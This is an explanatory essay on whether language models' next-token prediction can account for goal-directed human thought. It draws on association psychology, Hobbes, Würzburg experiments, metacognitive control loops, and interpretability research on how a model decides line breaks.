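# Whether next-token prediction can account for goal-directed human thought

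## Next-token prediction, free association and goal-directed thought

Developers train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. People who observe their own thinking often notice something that looks similar, as one thought leads to another in no planned order. Long before language models existed, philosophers and psychologists asked how far this kind of association can explain goal-directed thought. People are asking the question again because language models can write essays and solve problems one token at a time.

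In free association, each thought prompts the next, with no task to constrain it. *A Study of Association in Insanity* (Kent and Rosanoff, 1910) collected the first responses of 1,000 people to the word "bread", and 191 answered "food", 151 "butter", 148 "eat" and 88 "flour". Someone who continued from there might go from bread to butter, then to a farm visited in childhood, then to the smell of a wet dog. Goal-directed thought keeps or discards steps according to whether they serve a goal. If the same person has twelve guests coming at seven, bread again brings butter to mind, and perhaps the farm, but they drop the farm because it doesn't help them feed the guests. They keep the thoughts that one loaf feeds about five, so three loaves will do, and that the bakery shuts at six. When they remember that one guest can't eat wheat, they change the plan to rice.

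Free association and planning a dinner for twelve guests both proceed one thought at a time and draw on the same associations. Planning the dinner may also require a controller, meaning whatever registers that a thought is off the point and changes course. Or it may require nothing more, because the thought of the twelve guests can itself shape the thoughts that follow.

### How a language model produces text

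Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, define language modelling as the automated prediction of the next word in a sequence, a decades-old idea. In practice, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describe the usual way of building a vocabulary of tokens. A program starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbours, adds that pair to the vocabulary as a new symbol, and repeats. In their example, "abcababc" becomes "dcddc" when d replaces ab, and then "ede" when e replaces dc. On English text, the procedure expands roughly a hundred characters into a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens or more, in which most common words have their own token.

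Write $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ for the tokens of a text. At position $t$ the model computes $p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$, the probability of each possible token given all the tokens before it. The probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens is the product of these:

$$p(x_1, \ldots, x_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Training uses text that already exists. At each position the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the sum of these losses smaller:

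$$L = -\sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1})$$

Suppose the text so far is "She spread the butter on the", and the model regards only three tokens as possible.

| Next token | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|
| bread | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| toast | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| table | 0.1 | 2.30 |

If the training text continues with "toast", the loss is 1.20, and the adjustment makes "toast" somewhat more likely after this beginning and others like it. Over many texts, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in which the continuations occur. If "bread" follows in 50 per cent of cases, "toast" in 40 per cent and "table" in 10 per cent, the average loss is 0.97 with the probabilities in the table and 0.94 with the matching probabilities.

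Generating text requires a rule for choosing each token. Commonly, a program samples a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so that "toast" comes up three times in ten, then appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The program could instead take the most probable token every time, but this does not in general produce the most probable text. Suppose that no token has a probability above 0.2 after "bread", while a full stop has a probability of 0.5 after "toast". Then the best two-token continuation starting with "bread" has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, while "toast" plus a full stop has 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so choosing "bread" first misses the more probable continuation.

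A base model has had only the training just described. Post-training trains it further using examples, human ratings or reward. To make a reasoning model, developers use reinforcement learning to post-train a model to write a long chain of thought before it answers. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely.

### Planning and the chain rule

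A system that writes this way may still be able to plan. The product formula is the chain rule of probability, which holds for every distribution over texts, whatever its source. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, as a consequence, if a predictor's next-token probabilities equal the conditional probabilities of any given source of texts, sampling from it one token at a time yields texts with exactly the source's distribution.

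A cook might settle an entire menu before writing a word of it. Some next-token predictor reproduces the distribution of this cook's menus, and its menus are as coherent as the cook's, although it produces them one token at a time. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that the left-to-right product of conditional probabilities is only one way to factor the distribution. The same distribution can be factored equally well from the last token to the first, and this is not evidence that the cook thinks backwards.

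So producing one token at a time does not by itself rule out planning. The chain rule shows little more than that. It guarantees that a suitable predictor exists, but not that training will find it, and it does not specify how the predictor must compute its probabilities. The right probability for "soup" as the first word of a menu may depend on how the remaining courses could go, in which case the planning takes place within the computation of that single probability.

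*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) describes a class of models for which each next-token probability is easy to compute, but finding the most probable complete text can be hard. It can also be hard to condition exactly on a requirement that applies to the whole text, such as keeping a menu under a budget.

Sceptics also object that errors accumulate. If each token has a 0.01 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake within 200 tokens is above 0.86. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept the arithmetic but argue that it concerns how a plan is carried out. The model may have learned a good plan but make mistakes while writing, in which case a procedure that checks the text and backtracks could recover the plan. They worry instead that the model may never learn to look ahead, because in training it is always given the correct earlier tokens.

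### Three meanings of "next-token predictor"

Much of the argument over whether a language model is "just a next-token predictor" arises because the phrase has three meanings. It can describe how the model outputs text, what its training rewarded, or what it computes internally.

The phrase "next-token prediction" describes how nearly every language model in wide use outputs text, including reasoning models. The exceptions are diffusion models, which, as Baptista and colleagues explain, work on a whole block of text at once and refine it in steps. The phrase also fits a person typing a letter, so it seems to tell us little about the writer.

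Next-token prediction fully describes how base models are trained, but only partly describes the training of other models. *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors* (McGoldrick, 2026) compares two chess programs. One has learned from a database of games to predict a grandmaster's next move, and the other picks the move with the best chance of winning. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the second a "next-move predictor". Reinforcement learning makes a language model more like the second program. Some tokens become more likely because attempts containing them succeeded, not because anyone had written them.

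Neither the form of a model's output nor its training objective shows what the model computes internally. For example, a model might give "391" a high probability after "17 times 23 is" because that string was in its training data, or because some part of the model multiplies the two numbers. The output and the loss on this example would be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, researchers have to change the numbers in the prompt or examine the model's activations (the numbers inside the model while it processes text).

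The popular slogans mostly mix up these meanings. "Just a next-token predictor" is true of how a model is trained or how it produces text, but people use it as a claim about how the model works inside. In Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander calls this a confusion of levels. People who call a model a "stochastic parrot" reason that because it learned from text, it must be repeating text. Bachmann and Nagarajan report a growing belief that a language model is a talented "improv artist", which assumes that a model producing text one word at a time has no plan.

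Defenders of the models use slogans with the same fault. "They are no longer next-token predictors" is true of how reasoning models are trained but false of how they produce output, and it doesn't explain what they compute internally. "People are next-token predictors too" usually rests on the theory that the brain learns by predicting its next sensory input, which Astral Codex Ten treats as a close but inexact analogue of a language model's training. Even if that theory is correct, it is about how a brain came to be organised and doesn't tell us what a person is doing while planning a dinner.

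### Free association in the laboratory, and Hobbes's two trains of thought

Free association became a laboratory method in the nineteenth century. In *Psychometric Experiments* (1879), Francis Galton went through a list of 75 words on four occasions about a month apart, timing himself and noting the first ideas that each word brought up. Only 289 of the 505 ideas were different, and 23 per cent of the total came from associations that occurred all four times. In *The Association Method* (1910), Jung asked people to answer each word as quickly as possible with the first word that came to mind, and he read slow or odd answers as signs of emotion. After a theft among hospital nurses, he tested three of them and suspected the one whose answers slowed most on words such as "banknote" and "pocketbook". Modern researchers pool many people's answers into norms, which now cover more than 12,000 English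 words. These norms are in effect tables of probabilities. In 1910, for example, the chance of "butter" given "bread" was about 15 per cent.

These experiments measure single associations rather than trains of thought. Galton made sure that his second idea always came from the word on his sheet, not from his first idea, and modern researchers likewise ask people to respond only to the word on the screen. The norms are therefore good evidence about what one word calls up, but rather indirect evidence about how thoughts follow one another when nobody interrupts them. Galton also divided thinking into ideas that present themselves by association and a process in which attention fixes those that are "germane to the topic on which the mind is set", and he studied only the association.

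Thomas Hobbes had made much the same distinction more than two centuries earlier, in *Leviathan* (1651). In chapter 3 he holds that no thought follows another entirely by chance, and that one can follow another only if something like that transition has happened before in the senses. Since different things have followed the same thing at different times, nobody can be certain what will come next, only that it will be something that has followed before. With frequencies added, this account is close to a table of word associations, or to the simplest kind of language model, which counts what has followed each word.

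Hobbes continues that some trains of thought are unguided, meaning that each thought connects sensibly to the next but no purpose directs the sequence. In his example, someone asked the value of a Roman penny during a conversation about the English civil war. Hobbes could reconstruct how the person got there. The war suggested the handing over of the king to his enemies, which suggested the handing over of Christ, which in turn suggested the thirty pence paid for that betrayal.

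Hobbes says other trains of thought are regulated by "desire and design" (in modern spelling). A desire brings to mind a means that has produced something similar before, then a means to that means, and so on until the thinker reaches something within their own power. For example, someone who wants to feed twelve people thinks of buying rice, then of finding a shop that is still open, then of putting on a coat. These thoughts also wander, but the end makes so strong an impression that it "comes often to mind" and brings them back. Hobbes cites an old precept, *respice finem*, or "look to the end".

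In Hobbes's account there is no separate overseer, and the goal is just another thought, though a stronger one that returns more often. Galton's wording suggests otherwise, since he describes attention acting on ideas that association has already delivered. Hobbes writes that wandering thoughts are quickly brought back, but he doesn't explain what detects that they have wandered. A thought of the dinner, for example, could return every few seconds without affecting the other thoughts. Association may account for purposeful thinking if the goal's return is enough to correct the lapse, but probably not if detecting the lapse requires a separate process.

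Kent and Rosanoff's table gives probabilities conditional on one word, whereas a language model's probabilities are conditional on everything in its context. Baptista and colleagues report that the context could hold 4,096 tokens in one widely used model and 128,000 in its successors. A line at the top stating that twelve guests arrive at seven can therefore affect the probability of every later token. Hobbes's thinker has to bring the goal back to mind, but a language model doesn't need this step because the goal stays in its input. Whether a given model makes good use of the goal is an empirical question.

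### What "account for" could mean

The claim that next-token prediction accounts for goal-directed thought may be about behaviour, meaning that a predictor can produce what people produce when they pursue a goal. The chain rule of probability supports only this version of the claim, because it guarantees that some predictor matches any given distribution of human texts. But texts record little of the thinking behind them. A shopping list may include rice but omit the three loaves its writer thought of first, so a model could match all such lists without having anything like the thoughts that produced them.

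A stronger claim is that human thought itself works by prediction, so that a person planning a dinner is doing the same sort of thing as a model extending a text. The evidence has to come largely from people, because a machine's success shows that a method can work, not that people use it. A pocket calculator similarly shows that long multiplication can be done mechanically, but not how a child does it.

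The remaining claim is that rewarding a system only for accurate prediction is enough to produce goal-directed thought in it. This could be true even if such thought needs a controller. People's writing often includes false starts, second thoughts and corrections, and a model that predicts such writing well might develop ways to notice and correct mistakes. Training on prediction would then be enough to produce goal-directed thought, even though "prediction" would be a poor description of that thought. Base models, which are trained only to predict text, are the natural test of this claim. A reasoning model that keeps to its goal is weaker evidence, because its training also rewarded success.

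## The view that thinking needs a controller as well as association

People who hold that goal-directed thought needs a controller usually grant that association supplies most of the material for such thought. They argue that a controller is also needed to check the thoughts that association produces.

Raymond Arnold (2020), in *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, came to a version of this view by observing his own thinking. While looking at GPT-2, an early language model, he noticed that most of his thinking seemed to consist of predicting what he would say next "using crude concept association" and then saying it. He asked whether he was "just GPT-2". A mathematician friend agreed that most people recombine their neighbours' ideas this way, but replied that "you can't get civilization from just that", so somebody must be thinking with models of how things work. Another mathematician added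 that young students often attempt proofs by trying to string technical terms together without seeing how they fit.

A controller that checks for mistakes can make long projects feasible. Suppose a proof takes 50 steps and each step has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The whole proof then has about an 8 per cent chance of being right. If the controller catches and repairs nine in ten of the bad steps, and leaves the good ones alone, the chance rises to about 78 per cent. But someone whose associations went wrong only once in 200 steps would do equally well without checking. The example therefore shows why a controller is useful, but not that every reliable thinker has one.

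Arnold thinks the extra ingredient is real but small. He says he takes up the next associated thought if it feels "good enough", meaning that he is optimistic about where it will lead. If nothing nearby feels good enough, he gives up or starts an effortful search. Meanwhile, he periodically asks whether a recent thought was bad, for instance because it was sloppy or anything he built on it would be flimsy. He called this the "check for badness" and believed GPT-2 had nothing like it. A commenter asked why anyone should trust introspection, given how often people are wrong about their own minds. The question is fair, since one person's report can't establish what his brain was doing, though it can help researchers decide what to look for.

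In *Thinking is Hard (for Humans)*, Jacob Falkovich (2026) defines reason as "controlling one’s thoughts in a directed, motivated way to achieve a goal". He contrasts it with anxious rumination, which the person does not control. His model is the God of Genesis 1, who has a reason for making the lights in the sky, makes them, and then checks the result and sees that they are good. However, a definition can't tell us how the mind works. If reason is controlled thought by definition, no uncontrolled process can count as reason, even if it can plan a dinner well. It is better to leave control out of the definition and find out what goal-directed thought requires.

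### From Würzburg to Lashley

In the early 1900s, psychologists connected with the University of Würzburg tested the standard theory that association alone explains the order of thoughts. Henry Watt, a student there, gave people a task, such as naming a part of something or a class it belongs to, and then showed them a word. He divided each trial into preparation, the appearance of the word, the search for an answer and the answer itself, and asked people to describe one stage at a time. They had little to report from the search, even though that was where the thinking should have happened. The task mattered most during the preparation. By the time people answered, they were often no longer aware of the task, but their answers still fitted it.

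Narziss Ach (1905), in *Über die Willenstätigkeit und das Denken* ("On the Activity of the Will and Thinking"), used numbers, which leave less room for interpretation. He showed people cards with two digits. In the three or four seconds before each card appeared, they resolved to add, subtract, multiply, divide or do nothing. A card with 6 and 2 therefore leads to 8, 4 or 12 depending on the resolution, although the digits and their past associations are the same each time. One participant always recited the sum silently. Over time, the other two found that the result came to mind directly after they saw the digits, at least on some trials. In another series, people saw a single digit and aimed to think of the number before or after it. The intended number came to mind with no thought in between in 61 of 78 trials for one participant and 50 of 83 for the other.

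Ach also used hypnosis, telling one man that he would later see two digits and would, of his own free will, say the number before the first and the number after the second. A few minutes after waking, the man saw a 6 and said "5". Ach showed him the 6 again and he said "7". In another session the instruction was to add the numbers on the first card. The man saw 6 and 2, said "8", and explained that he had said it by chance. He had felt a need to say 8, but denied having thought of a sum. Ach tested only one man this way, and hypnotised people may be unusually obliging. Still, the answers don't depend on introspection, and the change from 5 to 7 can't have come from the digit, which was 6 both times.

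To explain such results, Ach proposed that the idea of a goal produces "determining tendencies", which make later thoughts fit the goal's meaning. These operate alongside association and the tendency of recent ideas to return by themselves. A determining tendency does less than a controller, because it keeps a goal in force but doesn't check the result. But one of Ach's participants reported something like checking. On some trials the number came to mind first, and only then the word "following" or "preceding", as a test of whether the number was right.

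Defenders of association replied that the task is also an idea with its own associations, and that the next thought is the one that the task and the stimulus jointly favour. Otto Selz objected in 1913 that this theory predicts many more errors than people make. When people are asked for the opposite of "winter", for example, the idea of opposites calls up words that often appear in such pairs, including "cold", and "winter" also calls up "cold". "Cold" should therefore easily be the strongest response, yet people say "summer". In Selz's view, the task and the word combine into a single incomplete structure, "the opposite of winter is ...", which thinking completes.

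Karl Lashley, an American psychologist, made a related argument about sequences of action in *The Problem of Serial Order in Behavior* (1951). If each movement triggered the next, the movements themselves would have to determine their order. But a speaker makes nearly the same sounds in "right" and "tire", in opposite orders. A pianist may strike sixteen notes a second, which is too fast for the feeling of one stroke to trigger the next. Lashley concluded that some plan of the whole exists before the parts, and he borrowed the phrase "determining tendency" for part of this idea. The pianist example is good evidence for planning but, if anything, counts against constant monitoring, because nobody can check one note before playing the next at that speed.

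### A loop on a concrete problem

In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram proposed that the unit of behaviour is the test-operate-test-exit loop, in which a person acts until a check shows that the goal has been met. Someone hammering a nail checks whether the head is flush with the wood, strikes it if it isn't, and repeats this until it is. Loops can contain other loops. Striking the nail, for example, involves lifting the hammer until it is high enough and then bringing it down.

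In 1990 Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens applied the same idea to thinking about one's thinking. They distinguished an object level, where ordinary thinking happens, from a meta-level, which contains a simplified model of the object level. Monitoring carries information up to the meta-level, and control carries changes down. A student learning French vocabulary, for example, senses that she hasn't learned one of the words (monitoring) and spends another minute on it (control).

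A problem from Arnold illustrates how association and control work together. A bat and a ball cost $2.25 in total, and the bat costs $2.00 more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer that comes to mind is 25 cents. Someone who tests it finds that the bat would then cost $2.25 and the pair $2.50, which is 25 cents too much. They can use the size and direction of this error to correct the answer. Lowering the ball's price by one cent also lowers the bat's by one cent, so the total falls by two cents. The thinker therefore lowers the ball's price by 12.5 cents, to 12.5 cents. They test again, find that $0.125 plus $2.125 is $2.25, and can stop. In Nelson and Narens's terms, the proposed prices belong to the object level, noticing the extra 25 cents is monitoring, and the decision to lower the price is control.

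Arnold didn't solve it this way. He knew the trick from an older version of the puzzle, so he thought 25 cents was "probably wrong" without working out why. He knew to try something else, but not what. He turned to algebra, where the steps came to him by quick association, and got 12.5 cents. He didn't check the answer very carefully because he wanted a sample of his own thinking rather than the answer.

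Sometimes the mismatch changes the goal as well. In a comment on Arnold's post, Kaj Sotala retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire commander sees flames going up a laundry chute but no smoke outside, so he assumes the fire has just started and sends crews to spray water on it from above. They report that the fire has already got past them. He didn't expect this, so he goes outside, sees smoke coming from the roof, and realises that the fire has spread from the basement to the top floor. He stops trying to put it out quickly and starts getting people out of the building.

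The commander learned of his mistake from other people, whereas the person checking the price of the ball worked it out. One contributor to *If you factor out next token prediction*, an online discussion of what else human thinking involves, named "feedback from reality", which the commander had. But a report from outside is just more text for a predictor to condition on, so we learn more about a controller from mistakes that thinkers find on their own.

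The controller does not have to be active all the time. Sarah Constantin, in *Distinctions in Types of Thought*, suggests that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus would describe most adults as spending most of their time in effortless flow, interrupted when they have to plan or figure something out. A controller active only during those interruptions could still determine whether a person achieves a goal such as cooking dinner.

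### Goal as content and goal as organiser

Having a goal in mind is different from pursuing it. Someone washing the car might remember that twelve people are coming to dinner. Twelve reminds them of the apostles, the apostles of a painting, and the painting of a holiday in Milan. The goal was one of the thoughts in this sequence, but it had no more influence than any other. On another day, the same thought leads them to count the chairs, find only nine, and ask a neighbour for three more. Here the goal guides the sequence, and it can do so even if the words "twelve guests" never come back to mind.

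*Beyond Memory* (2026), a conference abstract on spontaneous thought, builds a theory on this distinction. In associative dynamics, the choice of the next thought is local, which means that it depends on the thought just before it and on some background weights. In goal-structured dynamics, the thinker maintains a goal across many transitions and chooses each thought for its usefulness in reaching that goal. Write $s_t$ for the thought at step $t$ and $g$ for the goal. The two kinds of stream are then

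$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, g),$$

where $g$ stays the same for many steps. The abstract also uses mind-wandering research to argue that people sometimes plan in this way without having set out to.

An associationist can object that $g$ is just a strong bias towards certain associations. *Beyond Memory* answers that a bias can change which thought wins a single local competition, but can't introduce something that governs selection over many steps. This seems too quick, because a bias that stays in place for twenty steps does govern selection over those steps, and its formula would be the one on the right. The argument about usefulness is harder for the associationist to answer. A bias towards dinner-related thoughts would favour candles and the soufflé that collapsed last year. Someone choosing thoughts for their usefulness would also think of moving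 the car so that the guests can park, which has little to do with dinner. If people regularly arrive at thoughts that are useful but only weakly associated with the goal, a simple bias won't explain it, though a bias learned from what turned out to be useful might.

### The argument in premises

The case for a controller can now go into five premises.

1. What follows a given thought depends on the thinker's goal as well as on the thought.
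2. A chain in which each thought depends only on the one before it can't produce this, so the goal has to persist across steps.
3. People make mistakes on the way to a goal and correct many of them without help.
4. To correct a mistake, a thinker has to register that a step fails the goal, and then change a later step because of it.
5. Whatever registers the failure and makes the change is a controller.

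Goal-directed thought therefore needs a controller, at least when it corrects itself. This conclusion depends on the goal persisting, because a step can fail to serve a goal only while the thinker still has that goal.

Ach's experiments leave little doubt that the goal affects what comes next. The claim about chains is also true, but it doesn't rule out a language model, because the model's context includes the goal. Given "add" and the digits 6 and 2, the model will produce 8, and given "subtract" it will produce 4. Selz's argument doesn't rule out such a model either, because the model can respond to "the opposite of winter" as a unit and need not combine separate associations with "opposite" and "winter". A model can also choose its own task, as Ach's participants did on each card, by writing "now I will add" before it answers. The need for a lasting goal is therefore no reason to think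 that prediction falls short. The remaining argument for a controller concerns the correction of mistakes.

We know from everyday experience that people correct some of their own mistakes, but not how often they succeed. They can correct a method as well as an answer. Arnold describes listing half-remembered explanations for something, realising that this was a poor strategy, and listing the facts he knew instead.

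The argument's most disputable premise is that correction requires registering a failure. Hobbes's thinker gets back on track because the goal keeps returning to mind, and perhaps nothing has to notice that the thoughts have wandered, just as a marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom without detecting that it has left. This explains a return to the topic quite well, but not the correction of a mistake made while staying on the topic. In the bat-and-ball problem, the mistaken thought "The ball costs 25 cents" is already on topic, so a stronger pull towards the problem wouldn't remove it. Something has to respond differently to 25 cents than to 12.5, based on the conditions the prices must meet. The premise therefore looks sound for errors of this kind, but doubtful for mere wandering.

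The last premise is true by definition, which limits what the conclusion can show. It doesn't show that the controller must be a separate part of the mind. One commenter on Arnold's post called associative "babble" the machine code of the brain, on which everything else, including systematic reasoning, has to run. A controller could be a program running on that machine code.

For the same reason, the conclusion doesn't contradict the claim that a thinker is a next-token predictor in its outward form. Suppose a thinker computes a mismatch signal from its thoughts so far, including the goal, so that $m_t = f(s_1, \ldots, s_t)$, and uses the signal to choose what comes next. Since $m_t$ is fixed once the earlier thoughts are fixed,

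$$p(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t, m_t) = p(s_{t+1} \mid s_1, \ldots, s_t).$$

A thinker with this kind of controller looks like any other predictor from the outside, so finding a controller requires checking whether something in the computation plays the role of $m_t$.

### Whether the controller needs a controller

If thinking needs a controller, the controller would seem to need its own controller, and so on without end. The usual reply is that a controller can be much simpler than the process it controls. A thermostat compares the temperature with a setting and switches the heating on or off. It can do this without understanding warmth and without a second thermostat to supervise it. Similarly, finding that $2.50 is more than $2.25 is much simpler than devising a theory of prices.

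Nelson and Narens allowed for more than two levels, but people clearly don't keep adding levels indefinitely, so at some point the controller runs unchecked and can go wrong without anyone noticing. In experiments from 1988, Nelson and Jacob Leonesio asked people to master every item on a list. People spent much longer on the difficult items, but the extra time improved their memory of few or none of them. They had noticed the difficulty and responded to it, but they didn't notice that the response wasn't working.

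A harder version of the objection is that someone has to choose a thermostat's temperature, so a thinker's standards might also have to come from another thinker inside. Arnold suggests that people learn their standards. A toddler touches a hot stove, and afterwards the thought of touching it brings up the pain. Then a parent's shout comes to stand for the pain, and later the child only has to imagine the shout. When Arnold, as an adult, starts to write careless code, he pictures his colleagues complaining about it and stops. He doubts that he reaches the bad feeling by predicting the consequences one by one, since the shout may come many steps after the dangerous act. He thinks the situation calls up the feeling directly.

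If the controller's standards come from learning, there is no need for an endless series of controllers, each watching the one before. But this answer concedes that the controller itself works by association. A careless line of code calls up an imagined complaint, the complaint calls up a better method, and each of these links is an association. They differ from the link between bread and butter because they evaluate other thoughts and redirect them. The claim that thinking needs a controller as well as association then becomes the claim that some associations must evaluate and redirect other thoughts. That is still a substantive claim, because a mind could have many associations and none that did this.

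### Four tests for a controller

The argument is about a function, so it applies to any system that might serve that function, whatever it is made of. A system has an equivalent capacity if it keeps a goal over many steps, detects a mismatch with the goal, and changes its next step because of the mismatch, provided this happens in its computation and not only in its wording. A system can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. Lashley's pianist follows a plan without checking each note, and Nelson and Leonesio's participants noticed a difficulty without finding a useful response to it.

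To test for a lasting goal, a researcher can state the goal once, add steps or distractions that would lead away from it, and check whether later steps still serve it. If the goal guides those steps, changing only the goal should change them. Repeated mention of the goal isn't enough evidence, since a goal can recur in a stream of thought without guiding it.

To test whether a system detects mismatches, a researcher needs to separate errors from sentences that merely sound odd. If a loaf feeds five people, "three loaves will do" is correct for twelve guests and wrong for thirty. A system that detects mismatches should respond differently to the sentence in the two cases. If it responds only to sentences that are odd in themselves, it may be detecting unusual text, which doesn't require a goal.

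To meet the requirement, a system must change its next step because it registered a mismatch, so lucky repairs don't count. A writer who revises every sentence will fix some errors without noticing any of them. Researchers should therefore compare what happens after wrong steps with what happens after right ones, and ideally suppress whatever registered the mismatch to see whether the correction disappears.

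The last requirement is the hardest to check. A system could have learned from human writing that "wait, that's wrong" often precedes a second attempt, and produce the phrase about as often after good steps as after bad ones. It could also correct itself without saying so. Researchers can look inside a language model for activations that track the mismatch and alter them without changing the text. If the next step changes accordingly, the mismatch was helping to guide it. Researchers disagree about whether models have internal states they can use in this way. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports representations that a model can describe and modulate, while *LLM Introspection* (Derek Shiller, 2026) calls the current results on introspection "fairly messy".

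What people say about their thinking is also unreliable. The hypnotised man who said "8" was adding, as instructed, but he sincerely reported that the number had come to him by chance.

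## The view that prediction describes training and not thinking

Some people think the argument over controllers confuses how a brain or a language model learned with how it thinks. In their view, prediction describes only the learning, and the system could have learned anything that helps with prediction, possibly including a controller. Scott Alexander's essay on Astral Codex Ten makes this case one level at a time.

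At the outermost level, evolution selects genomes for survival and reproduction. A genome can't contain the vocabulary of a child's native language or the face of a particular mother, so evolution produced brains that learn from experience. Alexander thinks brains' most powerful way to learn is to predict the next sensory input and adjust their synapses towards whatever would have predicted it better. AI companies similarly couldn't write down everything a model should know, so they used learning rules, the most powerful of which was next-token prediction.

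The procedures that the learning rule produced are one level below it. Alexander suggests, admitting that he is oversimplifying, that children learn to add partly because adding is the only way to predict how a teacher will finish "three plus three is ...". But adults doing sums carry the one, and don't feel that they are predicting anything. The next level down consists of mechanisms that nobody can observe in themselves.

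| Level | Person | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| What shaped the design | Evolution, through reproduction | Companies, for profit |
| Main learning rule | Predicting the next sensory input | Predicting the next token |
| What learning produced | Carrying the one; knowing that tigers pounce | Knowledge and procedures that improve prediction |
| What carries it out | Activity in neurons | Activations |

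Alexander concludes that people and models are predictors on the same level of this table, and that neither is "just" a predictor on the levels below. He compares the slogan to calling people survival-and-reproduction machines. A monk vows celibacy using a brain that evolved because it helped his ancestors reproduce. He notes that the comparison is slightly off, because reproduction belongs to the outermost level and token prediction to the one below it.

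The example of the monk shows that a mind need not share the aim of the process that shaped it, but the training task may still matter after training ends. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that next-word prediction still influences how trained models behave, and Alexander acknowledges that the particular prediction task affects a system's strengths and weaknesses.

In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object that calling LLMs next-token predictors explains too little. Suppose one model answers questions about baseball and another gives baking advice. Both predict tokens, so token prediction can't be why the baseball model is bad at explaining how to whisk an egg. They also argue that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh began as wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started developing it as one. They think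 WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because its makers never redeveloped it for that use. They compare chatbots to Play-Doh because post-training develops them for uses other than prediction. By the same standard, a base model seems to be more like WD-40, since nobody has developed it for anything but prediction.

### How a model decides where to break a line

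Alexander's best evidence about what goes on inside a model concerns text with a fixed line width. A line break is a token, so deciding where to put one is next-token prediction. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

In one example, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long. Adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits because it brings the line to only 46. The model's input is a list of tokens, which doesn't show how full the line is. The researchers found activations inside the model that track the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines. The model combines these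 to estimate the room left, then compares that with the length of the word it is about to write.

The researchers tested this account by editing the model's activations. When they removed the part that carries the character count, predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. When they substituted a different count, the model's prediction about whether to break the line changed.

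So even on a pure prediction task, "it predicts the next token" leaves out the counting and comparing that produce the prediction. The procedure also resembles a small controller, because the next token changes when the word doesn't fit in the remaining space. But this happens before any mistake has been made, so it isn't yet error correction.

Alexander suggests that human thoughts rest on equally strange structures, and points to the cells that help people track their location, whose activity has the shape of a doughnut's surface. He attributes such structures to predictive learning in both cases, but this is doubtful for humans. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* that the wiring of this system seems largely in place before an animal has explored anywhere, and that movement then calibrates it. Evolution may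 therefore explain more of this structure than learning does.

### Predicting a physicist

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, part of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that good enough prediction requires thought. It gives the example of an internet transcript in which a student asks a physics professor a question, and the professor thinks in silence before answering. Predicting the answer means predicting how the professor will understand the question, what they know and how they will apply it. An AI that can predict a physicist's novel answer the first time it appears must be able to reason about physics at least as well as that physicist.

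The argument is persuasive about a predictor this good, but training doesn't guarantee one. Suppose only 10 tokens in a transcript of 1,000 depend on new physics. If a model gives each of those tokens a probability of 0.01 when it could have given 0.5, its average loss per token is only about 0.04 higher, so training pushes it only weakly towards learning the physics.

Accurate prediction can also come from a simpler method than working out the underlying laws. Kepler, for example, predicted planetary orbits using ellipses, without Newton's laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on simulated orbits, and it predicted orbits well even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, which should come fairly easily to a model that has learned Newton's mechanics. The forces it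 gave implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for different parts of the data.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to the model's design. The original model had divided each coordinate into 7,000 tokens, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise to the training examples. Given a long history of positions, their model fitted ellipses, as Kepler did. When it was given only the most recent positions, it came to represent forces. The task was prediction in both cases, so the task alone didn't determine what the model learned.

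Predicting a professor's answer to a new question is a better case for the argument than predicting another orbit, because the predictor has no curve to extend. But an accurate predictor of a careless professor would reproduce the professor's mistakes, so it might be able to do physics without aiming at the right answer.

### One act with two explanations

If prediction and goals belong to different levels, each could explain the same act. One online writer gives the example of Jim, a driver who has just turned on his turn signal. In terms of goals, he wants to warn other drivers that he is changing lanes, and he is changing lanes because he wants to take the next exit, which is the quickest way to the job that pays him. In terms of prediction, each situation prompts Jim to do what he normally does in it: he commutes on workdays, changes lanes near his exit, and signals when he changes lanes.

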